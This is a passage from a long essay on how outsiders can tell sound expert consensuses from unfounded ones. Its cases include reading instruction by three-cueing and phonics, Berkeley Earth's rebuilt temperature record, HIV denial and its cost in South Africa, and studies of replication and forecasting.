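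In *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) obtained state reading scores for 9,879 pupils in third grade and 6,345 in fourth. Pupils who had received Reading Recovery tutoring scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations below similar pupils who had not, a gap of half to one full grade level. An average tutored child would rank between about the 33rd and 42nd percentiles of the comparison group. "It's not what we expected, and it's concerning," May told APM Reports (2022).

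In *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*, the Reading Recovery Council of North America, the programme's own association, welcomes the first-grade gains but calls the method behind the long-term result flawed. May and Blakeney (2022) had already checked that method against the randomised trial in *Replication of Short-Term Experimental Impacts of Reading Recovery's Investing in Innovation Fund*, and reported that their evidence confirmed its validity in first grade.

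That check can't rule out bias from missing third-grade scores. The study covered more than 1,800 schools, so if each contributed at least ten pupils, it began with at least 18,000. At least 45% of them would have no third-grade score. If the pupils without scores on one side of the cutoff differed from those on the other, the result could be misleading.

Even if the harm was real, cueing may not have caused it. Reading Recovery includes much besides cueing, and schools may have withdrawn extra help from tutored children who seemed to have caught up. Still, the pattern fits what critics of cueing would expect, because a child can rely on pictures and memorised sentences in first grade but not in the longer books of third grade.

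### Why teachers kept believing it

Goodman's theory suited people who thought of children as natural learners. *Goodman on Reading* rejects the view that learning written language differs fundamentally from learning to speak. Children learn to talk without lessons in separate sounds, so by Goodman's reasoning phonics drill is unnecessary as well as dull. In the United States, conservatives campaigned for phonics and George W. Bush's administration funded it, which gave teachers who disliked their politics another reason to distrust it.

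The theory also had respectable backing. Goodman was president of the International Reading Association, a leading professional body, in 1980–81, and according to Wikipedia's *Ken Goodman*, he received some of the field's highest honours. The educational publisher Heinemann says in its description of his book *On Reading* that his theories became "virtually institutionalized". New teachers learned cueing from people who believed in it, and many had no other method. Goldberg told Hanford that she had never encountered the contrary research during her training or at work. Teachers trusted the materials bought by officials, who in turn trusted the market. Heinemann, which sold Calkins's programme and a similar one by Irene Fountas and Gay Su Pinnell, earned roughly $500 million in 2018.

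Classroom experience did little to correct the belief. Researchers estimate that perhaps 40% of children will learn to read no matter how they are taught, and their success made the method look good. Others appeared to read well until about third grade, when books have fewer pictures and harder words. By then they usually had a different teacher, so the kindergarten teacher got poor feedback on whether the method had worked.

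Some believers could also explain away the experiments. When Hanford interviewed Goodman, who was then 91, he said that a child who reads "horse" as "pony" has still understood the story. He thought scientists were too preoccupied with recognising words, and said of his own observations, "My science is different." If reading words accurately is not the goal, an experiment showing that guessing produces inaccurate reading does not count against teaching children to guess.

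American teachers accepted this method freely, whereas Soviet biologists were forced to agree with the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his views. The authorities then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and removed genetics from teaching, and Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964. Geneticists abroad could easily tell that the consensus was unfounded. They could do the experiments themselves, and they knew that Soviet colleagues who disagreed risked their jobs or worse, so their agreement was not evidence that he was right. A parent in Michigan or California had no such clue, because the teachers sincerely agreed and were free to say otherwise.

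### Two groups of experts

As with the genes for depression, the answer a layperson got depended on which experts they asked. In the early 1990s the psychologist Marilyn Adams, who had just written a book on how children learn to read, spoke to teachers and officials in Sacramento. One of them asked how her findings related to the three-cueing system. Adams had never heard of it, and the teachers were astonished that an expert on reading hadn't.

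At first there were few researchers, and they mostly talked to one another. Stanovich told West that in 1979 almost the whole field could have fit in one bar after a conference, and that little of its work reached schools before 1985. Official reports in the United States, Britain and Australia later endorsed phonics. Many whole-language supporters responded by adding some phonics and calling the result "balanced literacy", but they kept teaching cueing.

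Some people noticed the problem without knowing the research. Molly Woodworth, a mother in Michigan who had struggled with reading since childhood, was helping in her daughter's kindergarten class when the teacher told the children to look at the picture and the first letter to work out a word. Woodworth recognised the tricks she had used to hide that she couldn't read well. In Oakland, Goldberg taught some pupils with cueing and others with phonics, and within months saw the phonics group doing better. Her informal comparison might have misled her, but it agreed with the experiments she later read.

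Hanford compared the psychologists' findings with the lessons schools were buying, which neither group of experts had managed to do for the public, and asked the people who wrote those lessons to explain the difference. Calkins, Fountas and Pinnell declined to be interviewed. During the pandemic, many parents watched reading lessons at home for the first time, as the Star Tribune's *The story we've been sold about how kids learn to read* points out. Hanford's podcast *Sold a Story* brought the subject to a much larger audience in 2022.

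In *Is Emily Hanford right?*, Timothy Shanahan, a reading researcher who served on the National Reading Panel, calls Hanford's main claims sound and well supported. But he thinks she puts too much emphasis on the motives of people whose theories failed.

States including Arkansas, Louisiana, Indiana and Ohio have since banned or restricted three-cueing. In 2022 Calkins added daily whole-class phonics lessons to her programme, and the following year Columbia University's Teachers College closed the training organisation she had founded there. The Reading Recovery Council sued Ohio over its ban in 2023, and in December 2024 two mothers in Massachusetts sued Calkins, Fountas, Pinnell and their publishers for deceptive marketing.

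### The case for balanced literacy

In a 2019 essay responding to her critics, Calkins argued that no one owns the phrase "the science of reading" and that her approach already included phonics. Supporters of balanced literacy also point out that letters are one of the three cues, and ask why a child who is stuck shouldn't use every available clue.

Critics of this mixture object that guessing can replace sounding out. Readers learn to recognize a word on sight by connecting its letters with its pronunciation and meaning. The psychologist David Kilpatrick told Hanford that a child who focuses on the picture misses the chance to make that connection. This mechanism is plausible and fits the laboratory work, but there is much less direct evidence on how much cueing harms children who also get good phonics lessons.

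Clay's defenders say that critics attack a simplified version of her ideas. Reading Recovery Council of North America's *The Stories We Tell Ourselves* notes that Clay did not originate the three-cueing model and suggests that trainers may have used it to make a complex theory easier to teach. This defense may be fair for some of her work, but Clay did write that an efficient reader "relies mostly on the sentence and its meaning" and uses only selected features of the words, which the experiments contradict.

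A group of educators published an open letter accusing Hanford of reducing the teaching of reading to phonics, though she had described vocabulary lessons as well as phonics in a classroom she admired. *For the students we wish we'd taught better*, a reply in The Hechinger Report, notes that the letter never mentioned three-cueing.

### Is the evidence for phonics overstated?

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, challenges the reformers. In his article summarising the National Reading Panel's results, he reviews 12 meta-analyses and finds little or no evidence that systematic phonics works better than the usual alternatives. He describes authors overstating results and later writers repeating the overstatement, a pattern also described in the citation studies of irrigation and muscle disease.

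His main argument is that the panel's comparison groups combined classes that taught no phonics with classes that taught some as the need arose. Whole-language classes usually taught some, so a school choosing a method needs to know whether planned phonics works better than occasional phonics. When Camilli and colleagues separated the two kinds of comparison class in 2006, the advantage of planned phonics fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

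England provides evidence on a large scale. State schools there have had to teach systematic phonics since 2007, and since 2012 children aged five or six have taken a test in which they read real words and invented ones such as "fape". The pass rate rose from 58% in 2012 to 82% in 2018, but Bowers finds no clear improvement in national reading tests at ages seven and 11. The phonics test measures the skill that the lessons teach, so better scores need not mean better reading in general.

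Supporters have also cited England's rise in an international reading study, from 539 points in 2006 to 559 in 2016. They tend to leave out England's 2001 score of 553, from before the policy began.

In *Is Systematic Phonics More Effective Than Alternative Methods of Reading Instruction?*, Fletcher (2021) replies that the meta-analyses consistently favour explicit phonics and that its benefits last at least a year. He also denies that researchers want children to master every letter-sound rule before they attend to meaning. Fletcher is right that a small positive effect can matter even when an analysis can't distinguish it from zero. But he concedes that the evidence for teaching the rules in a fixed order is weak, and a fixed order is a large part of what "systematic" usually means.

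In his answer to Fletcher and two colleagues, Bowers welcomes their agreement that some people have exaggerated the evidence for phonics. EL Gazette (2024) describes a further exchange with Greg Brooks of Sheffield University, who defends systematic phonics. Bowers isn't neutral either, because he prefers an alternative that teaches how the meaningful parts of words shape their spelling.

None of this supports teaching children to guess words from context. Bowers says his review does not argue for whole language, and he accepts that children need to learn how letters represent sounds. He criticises the stronger claim that a planned programme of phonics has proved better than other teaching that includes phonics.

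The reform has some of the faults it was meant to correct. The National Reading Panel's summary said that phonics "proved much more effective" when it began by first grade, but the researchers' journal version warned that it might be premature to think phonics worked less well for older children. The report has over 24,000 citations, and many authors cite it for the stronger claim. But controlled experiments support phonics, and its critics can publish in the field's journals and get detailed answers.

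Laws could make any remaining errors harder to correct. Fletcher worries about legislation that prescribes methods, and even more about laws that name commercial programmes. Hanford told the interviewer Korbey that schools needed to take something away as well as add phonics, but she did not know whether a ban was the right way to do it. There is good evidence against teaching children to identify words by guessing, but much less to help a legislator choose a replacement. *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom* (Ungerer, Rastle and Armstrong, 2026) found that phonics programmes differ over which spelling rules to teach, in what order and with which example words, and that researchers know little about how these choices affect learning.

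## When the experts were right: outside challenges on global warming and HIV

Outside critics also attack sound consensuses, as two professors at the University of California, Berkeley, did. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the records that show the world is warming. He rebuilt the temperature record, found that the earlier ones were about right and said so. In 1987 the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg published his denial that HIV causes AIDS, and he had not withdrawn it when he died in January 2026.

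### A physicist checks the thermometers

In 2010 three groups kept the main records of world temperature: two American ones, at NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and a British one that included the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia. They estimated that the land had warmed by about 1.2°C since the early 1900s. In 2009 somebody published e-mails taken from the CRU, and climate sceptics read them as proof of tampering. Several inquiries found no manipulation of the data, but the suspicion remained.

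Muller recalls in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012) that problems in earlier studies had made him doubt "the very existence of global warming". He and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to build a new temperature record from the original measurements. In *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2011), his testimony to Congress, he listed $623,087 in funding. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder ran a company with large oil interests, gave $150,000 of it, and a fund created by Bill Gates gave $100,000.

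Muller may have been a milder sceptic than he later suggested. Carbon Brief's *The BEST is yet to come* questions the story of a dramatic conversion, and he called the existing groups' work "excellent" in his testimony.

Random errors matter little in a global average because they mostly cancel. *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* (Mosher and Hausfather, 2012), written by two people who worked on the project, puts the typical error in one station's monthly figure at 0.46°C. If 1,000 stations each err by that much independently, their average is typically off by only about 0.015°C. But errors that many stations share do not cancel, and the sceptics' objections were all about shared errors.

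One objection was that the groups had chosen stations that showed warming. They used between 4,500 and 8,500 of roughly 39,000 stations, and tended to prefer those with long records. A station with a long record may have started in a field outside a town and ended up among buildings. Muller's team first drew about 2% of all stations at random, so the selection could not favour those that showed warming. The sample showed about 0.7°C of warming since 1957, much as the earlier groups had found. The team later used nearly every station. Mosher and Hausfather report that the stations NASA and the CRU had left out gave the same result on their own.

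Sceptics also distrusted the corrections that scientists make when a station moves or gets a new thermometer. Suppose a station records yearly averages of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2°C, moves up a hill, and then records 9.3, 9.4 and 9.5°C. The combined record shows a fall of half a degree. The usual remedy is to estimate the effect of the move and adjust the figures. Berkeley Earth instead cut such records at the move and treated the pieces as separate stations. In this example, each piece shows a rise of 0.1°C a year. A computer program made the cuts, without anyone deciding individual cases, wherever there was a documented change, a long gap or a sudden departure from neighbouring stations. It divided 36,866 records into 179,928 pieces.

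The program combined the pieces by kriging, a statistical method for estimating values between measured points. Temperatures hundreds of kilometres apart tend to rise and fall together, so readings from nearby stations can be used to estimate the temperature at a place without a station. The program also used uncorrected readings where available, and gave less weight to stations whose readings differed greatly from their neighbours'. But if most stations in a region drifted gradually in the same wrong direction, comparing them with one another would not reveal the error.

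Growing cities could cause that kind of drift. Tokyo has warmed almost 2°C per century more than the rest of Japan. Cities cover less than 1% of the globe, but 27% of the stations in a widely used international collection are in cities of more than 50,000 people. Wickham, Rohde and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average*, used a satellite map to find 15,594 stations with no built-up area within a tenth of a degree, or about 11 kilometres north to south. They calculated the warming from these stations alone and then from all 36,869 stations.

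From 1950 to 2010 the full set warmed by 0.10°C per century less than the rural stations, with a margin of error of 0.24°C. Cities could therefore have added at most about 0.14°C to the warming trend of 1.9°C per century. The map dates from around 2001, so a station's surroundings could have been different before then, but population figures suggest that the rural sites had always been nearly empty.

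Two critics, McKitrick and Michaels, estimated that economic and social factors might account for half the warming measured between 1980 and 2002. Wickham and colleagues found that the two critics had spread each country's population evenly over its territory, which gave the Gobi Desert the same population as Beijing. Antarctica got the population of England because its weather stations counted as British. Wickham and colleagues did not establish how much these errors affected the estimate.

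Anthony Watts, a former television meteorologist who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That, supplied the data for another test. His team had inspected about 1,000 American weather stations and given 70% of them one of the two worst ratings, usually because they were within ten metres of an artificial heat source. By official standards, such stations can be wrong by 2°C or more. Watts let Berkeley Earth use the ratings before he published them.

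Muller, Curry and colleagues, in *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in the United States*, found that badly placed weather stations recorded 0.014°C per century less warming than the others. At the 95% confidence level, bad placement added less than 0.04°C per century to the measured warming. A thermometer beside a warm wall may read 2°C too high every year and still record the right rise. The team could run this test only in the United States, because nobody had rated stations elsewhere.

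### How the sceptics took the result

In *A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature*, Rohde, Muller and colleagues (2012) estimated that land temperature rose by 0.90 ± 0.05°C from the 1950s to the 2000s. The project's earlier estimate of warming, for the 50 years up to then, was 2% below NOAA's. RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, found the result not at all surprising.

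Watts had visited the team in early 2011 and promised to "accept whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong" (Skeptical Science, *Watts, Surface Stations and BEST*). According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming*, sceptical bloggers turned against the project after Muller gave Congress his first results on 31 March. That October, Watts called the team's release of its papers before peer review "troubling" (Morello, 2011, *Koch-backed research effort finds Earth is warming*).

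He also wrote that nobody had ever disputed that the earth was warmer than 100 or 150 years ago, and that sceptics questioned only how much it had warmed and why (Freethought Blogs, *Anthony Watts struggles with climate change facts*, 2011). But he had earlier told a think tank's readers that nobody could credibly assert "any significant 'global warming' in the 20th century" because of tampering (quoted in *Climate skeptics perform independent analysis, finally convinced Earth is getting warmer*, 2011).

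The complaint about peer review had some merit. Berkeley Earth submitted the urban study to the Journal of Geophysical Research in 2011, but it appeared in 2013 in the second issue of a new journal, 29 days after that journal received it. But Watts's promise had not mentioned peer review, and Berkeley Earth published its data and programs so that anyone could look for mistakes. Watts's own team had also found that average temperatures rose at nearly the same rate at good and bad stations. It found that bad placement exaggerated the rise in daily minimum temperatures and understated the rise in maximum ones, two trends that Berkeley Earth had not studied.

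The Cato Institute's *Best science not press release* also objected to the publicity and called the team "non-climatologist scientists", a complaint insiders more often make about outsiders. The main satellite records already showed the lower atmosphere warming, but a writer for the Independent Institute, another American think tank, claimed that satellites showed no atmospheric warming and concluded that the land data must be faulty. Four years later Rohde, Hausfather and Mosher (2015), in *Berkeley Earth*, were still answering accusations of fraud over adjustments to the data.

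Critics had a better case against Muller's next claim. In 2012 he announced that humans were "almost entirely the cause" of the warming. He reasoned that the temperature curve closely followed the rise in carbon dioxide, with brief dips after volcanic eruptions, and showed no trace of changes in the sun. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a co-author of the earlier papers, praised the data but called this analysis "way over simplistic". She was right that fitting curves cannot establish the cause, since many things have risen over 250 years, and Muller wrote that the match did not prove causation. The evidence that people caused most of the recent warming comes largely from other research, which Berkeley Earth did not test.

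### A virologist denies that HIV causes AIDS

Surveys suggest that many opponents of a scientific consensus know less about the subject than they think, but Duesberg was a leading expert on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In *Prof. Peter Duesberg*, Hehlmann (2026) credits him and Peter Vogt with detecting the first cancer-causing genes in viruses in 1970. He joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1986, and the National Institutes of Health gave him an Outstanding Investigator award that ran from 1985 to 1992.

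Duesberg said of HIV, "That virus is a pussycat," according to Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026). He held that it was harmless and that AIDS came from recreational drugs, the medicines doctors gave to infected people, and other noninfectious causes.

Some of his arguments looked reasonable at first. The virus was hard to find in patients' blood cells, and people fell ill only years after infection, when they already had antibodies. Many early patients had used drugs heavily. Others had haemophilia, a bleeding disorder treated with clotting products made from other people's blood. *UK Infected Blood Inquiry*, a historical review, reports that in February 1984 the virologist Richard Tedder still thought AIDS in these patients might come from either an infection or repeated infusions of foreign proteins. Later work found that the clotting products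 did alter the immune cells of patients without the virus.

Duesberg also argued that HIV had not met Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease. One rule is that the microbe must produce the disease in a new host, and researchers could not ethically infect people to test this. He pointed out that doctors increasingly used a positive HIV test to diagnose AIDS, so a close match between the virus and the diagnosis was weaker evidence that HIV caused AIDS than it seemed.

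Researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar habits to separate the effects of the virus from those of drug use. A team in Vancouver followed 715 gay men for a median of more than eight years. All 136 who developed AIDS were among the 365 with HIV, although the 350 without HIV also reported considerable drug use.

British researchers counted deaths, which do not depend on how AIDS is defined. Before the epidemic, about eight in 1,000 patients with severe haemophilia died each year. Between 1985 and 1992, the rate stayed at eight among those without HIV but rose to 81 among those with it. Both groups had used clotting products, so the foreign proteins in them could not account for the tenfold difference.

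Babies and surgical patients who received infected blood also developed AIDS, though they had neither haemophilia nor a drug habit. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* describes how accidental infections among laboratory workers and dental patients, together with animal experiments, appeared to satisfy Koch's postulates.

Better treatment also tested Duesberg's claim that AZT, the first HIV drug, caused AIDS. The claim was harder to dismiss in the early 1990s because AZT has serious side effects and gave little lasting benefit on its own. In the mid-1990s doctors began combining several drugs, including a new class called protease inhibitors. If HIV drugs caused AIDS, taking more of them should have killed patients faster. Instead, the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

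### When people acted on the denial

Researchers expected HIV denial to fade once treatment worked, but it gained new followers. In the United States, Christine Maggiore, who had HIV, founded a group that promoted the denial, and Duesberg sat on its advisory board. *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* reports that she took no antiretroviral drugs while pregnant or breastfeeding, and that her young daughter died of HIV-related pneumonia in 2005.

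The consequences were far greater in South Africa, where about one pregnant woman in five had HIV by 2000. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* describes how Thabo Mbeki, shortly before he became president, saw a newspaper article by a magistrate with no scientific training, who had drawn on American denialist writing. Mbeki and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether the drugs were safe.

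*Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that Duesberg served on Mbeki's advisory panel. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS. According to the 2025 article *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, the minister dismissed antiretrovirals as a drug-company conspiracy and recommended diets and alternative medicines.

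In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated the cost. They compared the number of people who received antiretrovirals between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarises their results:

| Missed opportunity | People affected | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people with HIV | More than 330,000 deaths | 2.2 million |
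| Preventing mothers from infecting their babies | 35,000 babies infected | 1.6 million |

These figures imply a loss of six to seven years of life per untreated person and about 46 per infected child. The calculation does not assume that treatment would have given adults a normal lifespan.

The totals depend heavily on how quickly a willing government could have expanded treatment. If it could have reached only half as many extra people, the losses would be roughly half as large, still an enormous number of deaths. The estimate measures the losses from the government's delay, but it does not show how much of that delay was due to Duesberg. Mbeki came across these ideas through other people, and his government also distrusted the drug companies.

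### What Muller did that Duesberg did not

Muller's objections could be tested. If cities had caused the recorded warming, rural stations should have shown much less of it. If poor placement had caused it, the stations Watts rated worst should have warmed fastest. Muller told Congress that his first result agreed with the older records but that further corrections might change that. He had not said publicly what figure would change his mind, but he chose comparisons that could count against him, gathered the data and reported what he found.

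Duesberg's theory was also testable. It implied that drug users without HIV should develop AIDS and that patients on several antiretrovirals should die sooner. Others tested both predictions, and both failed. Duesberg disputed the comparisons and kept his conclusion.

Changing his mind was probably easier for Muller than it would have been for Duesberg. Muller was already well known for other work, and his doubts were about measurements that he could check within a couple of years. Duesberg had spent years defending a position that most of his colleagues rejected, and accepting the evidence would have meant admitting that his advice was dangerous.

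A critic's promise to accept the result is a weak sign by itself, since Watts made one and broke it. Stubbornness isn't always a fault, either. Nick Brown was right to keep pressing his criticism of the positivity ratio after a journal rejected it, because nobody had answered his argument. Duesberg also persisted, but researchers had answered his main arguments by the late 1990s.

### The same accusations in both kinds of case

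Duesberg argued that money, careers and conformity sustained the HIV theory. He published a 722-page book on the subject in 1996, and in the 2000s *Harper's Magazine* ran an article by the journalist Celia Farber with "the Corruption of Medical Science" in its title. Critics who were right about other fields made very similar complaints, and such complaints often had some basis whether or not the critics were right.

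| Complaint | Where the consensus was unfounded | Where the consensus was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Experts profit from the belief | Purdue paid for courses that played down the risk of addiction | Robert Gallo's team patented an HIV test, and companies earned money from HIV drugs |
| Careers depend on it | Dentists who found bite mark matches could expect more work from prosecutors | HIV researchers had built their reputations and grants on the virus |
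| Journals shut out critics | *American Psychologist* at first rejected Brown's critique without review | The editor of *Nature* refused Duesberg a right of reply in 1993 |

The official announcement of the cause of AIDS also gave critics something to complain about. Pichi, Romani and colleagues (2014) recount in *Think Out of the Box, Think Out of the Eye* that the US health secretary named the virus as the cause in April 1984, before any American study of it had appeared. A French team had described the virus the year before, but an outsider could easily have thought the announcement was driven by politics rather than science.

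Such complaints settle little because critics also make them against sound consensuses. Suppose, for illustration, that critics accuse the experts of self-interest in 90% of cases where a consensus is unfounded and in 90% of cases where it is sound. By Bayes' rule, the accusation then multiplies the odds that the consensus is unfounded by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds don't change. An accusation is strong evidence only if critics make it much more often against unfounded consensuses than against sound ones.

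A documented interest is still a reason to discount what someone says and to look for evidence from people who do not share that interest. Such evidence existed for HIV. Gallo and the French team fought bitterly over credit for discovering the virus, so each had a reason to expose the other's mistakes, yet both concluded that it caused AIDS. The researchers who counted deaths among British haemophilia patients had no stake in Gallo's patent.

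Judging by motives would also have misled people about Berkeley Earth. Anyone who knew only that a Koch foundation paid for almost a quarter of the work might have expected it to find less warming than the government agencies had.

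## How well outsiders can tell a sound consensus from an unfounded one

Muller could settle his doubts about global warming because he had the money and the skill to rebuild the temperature record. Most people who doubt a consensus cannot do that, so they have to decide whether the experts are likely to be wrong before anyone has redone the work.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has defended deference to experts, argues that people who regularly side against experts need two claims to be true. The first is that a fair number of fields are so poor at finding the truth that a sensible outsider could do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which fields these are. Someone who is right about the first but wrong about the second will keep attacking sound fields and trusting bad ones.

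### How often published findings hold up

Most of the evidence on the first claim comes from replications, which test a published finding again with new data. SCORE, a programme funded by the US Department of Defense's research agency, produced a large set of them in 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from psychology, economics, education, political science, sociology and business.

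A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49% of the papers met that standard. About 40% showed no clear effect, and the remaining 10% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, so a typical finding explained about 6% of the variation in the original study and 1% in the replication.

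The headline replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old data with the new, so the original data counted towards their own confirmation. The sample also wasn't fully random, because the team drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but completed replications only for the 164 that somebody was able and willing to repeat.

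The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the programme's other checks. Researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers, so an outsider would usually have no data to test. When they repeated the original analysis on the same data for 143 papers, they got at least roughly the same answer for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the data as they thought best, and 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion. A paper's result on one kind of check was only weakly related to its result on another, so outsiders cannot rely on any single test.

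### Why a failed finding is not a failed consensus

These rates show that many published findings are weaker than they look. But a true finding can easily fail to replicate, so the rates don't show that half of what social scientists believe is false. If 100 drugs all work but each study has only a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, about 40 drugs will get a positive result in a first study, and about 16 of those will get one in a second. The replication rate is 40% even though every finding is true.

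van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, argue that much of science looks like this. They gathered results from about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, covering medicine, economics, psychology, ecology and other fields, and corrected for publication bias. They then estimated what would happen if someone repeated each study exactly. A result that only just reaches significance has a 30% to 44% chance of doing so again, depending on the collection. But the chance that it points in the right direction is between 81% and 97%.

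They also object that Ioannidis's formula treats every idea as either true or false and assumes the same power for every study of a true idea. They argue that, in practice, few effects are exactly zero and power varies continuously across studies.

This correction is fair, but the SCORE replications suggest that it is slightly too optimistic. Under the model, about 99% of the significant results for the claims in SCORE should have the right direction. Yet in 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Either more of the original results had the wrong direction than the model predicts, or some effects differ between groups of people. An effect can also have the right direction but be too small to matter. Van Zwet and colleagues exclude research that readers have good reason to distrust, which would include most of the small studies of genes for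 depression.

Even a plainly false finding may have little bearing on what a field believes. Most SCORE papers contributed a single claim, and a field seldom reaches agreement because of one paper. The consensus that HIV causes AIDS rested on several separate kinds of evidence, and for it to be wrong, all of them would have had to be misleading in the same direction.

A consensus can also be unfounded even if its findings replicate. A replication project would probably have scored Porter and Jick's letter as a success, because the mistake was applying their count to patients outside hospital, not the count itself.

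The replication rate is therefore a poor guide to how many consensuses are unfounded. To estimate that, researchers would have to test a random sample of consensuses, including dull ones that nobody has questioned, and none of these projects attempted this.

### Forecasting which findings will hold up

The second claim is easier to measure, at least for single findings. Researchers can ask people to predict the result of a replication before anyone knows it, then count how often the predictions are right.

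Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was, in phrases such as "this qualifies as strong evidence", were right 67% of the time.

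Participants did best on the findings they felt surest about. Singal (2019), in *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?*, reports that the finding they trusted least came from a 2012 paper in *Science*. The paper claimed that people who looked at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* rated their belief in God 20 points lower, on a scale of 100, than people who looked at a statue of a discus thrower. The finding did not replicate, and the paper's lead author later called the study "outright silly".

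Researchers do better than laypeople, particularly when they can bet. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out only if a finding replicates, so the final price serves as a group forecast. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings, of which 51 replicated. The markets predicted 76 of the outcomes correctly, and a survey of the same traders predicted 68. The markets also helped identify findings that would not replicate. Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been right 51 times, so the markets' correct predictions of failure must have outnumbered their incorrect ones by 25.

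The laypeople's 27 findings came from two of these four projects. Across all 45 findings in those two projects, the markets were right about 36, or 80%. Laypeople who knew the strength of the evidence were right 67% of the time. Training may explain part of the gap, but markets also have the advantage of combining many people's judgements.

SCORE repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Its forecasters assessed 3,000 papers, and *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares their forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Typical accuracy was 73% for markets and 68% for groups that discussed each paper before giving estimates. The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78%, but those are the best results from several ways of combining the forecasts. With only 37 outcomes, any of these figures could easily be off by 15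 percentage points.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) found surprisingly little difference between undergraduates and more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers. Both groups predicted whether claims about the pandemic that had not yet been peer reviewed would replicate.

| Forecasters | Findings with a known outcome | Correct |
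|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a description (Hoogeveen and colleagues) | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople who also knew the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Researchers answering a survey (Gordon and colleagues) | 103 | 66% |
| The same researchers trading in a market | 103 | 73% |
| SCORE, markets | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE, group discussion | 37 | 68% |
| Undergraduates after discussion (Marcoci and colleagues) | 29 | 69% |
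| Experienced participants after discussion | 29 | 61% |

The scores in the last two rows overstate how well the groups judged the claims. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 66%, more than the experienced group did. Both groups' estimates were at most weakly related to the outcomes. The topics ranged from jokes during the Italian lockdown to the deaths of older Mexican adults, so hardly any participants can have specialized in all of them.

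Specialists can do badly on their own subject. Marcoci and colleagues describe a survey about five mouse studies of cancer, none of which replicated. The specialists surveyed had written an average of about 90 papers each, but they correctly predicted whether a replication would find a significant effect only 30% of the time. Five studies are too few to generalise from, but most other forecasters also tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. In the prediction markets that Gordon and his colleagues pooled, traders expected 63% of findings to replicate, and 49% did.

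Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for classic experiments on social psychology and decision making in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Market prices implied that 70% of the experiments would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.69. The researchers conclude that repeating a study tells you far more than asking people about it.

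Outsiders with some training can often pick out weak findings, and laypeople can pick out a few, but this ability may not carry over well to judging a consensus. Laypeople in these experiments seem to have relied mainly on plausibility, and the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* notes that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. But many unfounded consensuses were plausible. Jurors thought that a bruise could match a set of teeth, and teachers thought that a picture could help a child to read. Judging by plausibility would have helped outsiders detect the problem with the positivity ratio, but few other unfounded consensuses.

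### Software that looks for errors

So far, outsiders can get little help from computers in predicting replication, even though computers can read thousands of papers and have no career in the field. SCORE paid three teams to build automated systems for this. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the systems could imitate human judgements to some extent but could not tell the claims that replicated from those that did not.

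Entries in a public contest to predict whether claims would replicate did somewhat better. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, their median accuracy was 51% in the first round and 63% in the second. The Center for Open Science reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat a program that gave every claim a 50% chance of replicating, but all 15 teams in the second round beat it with their best model.

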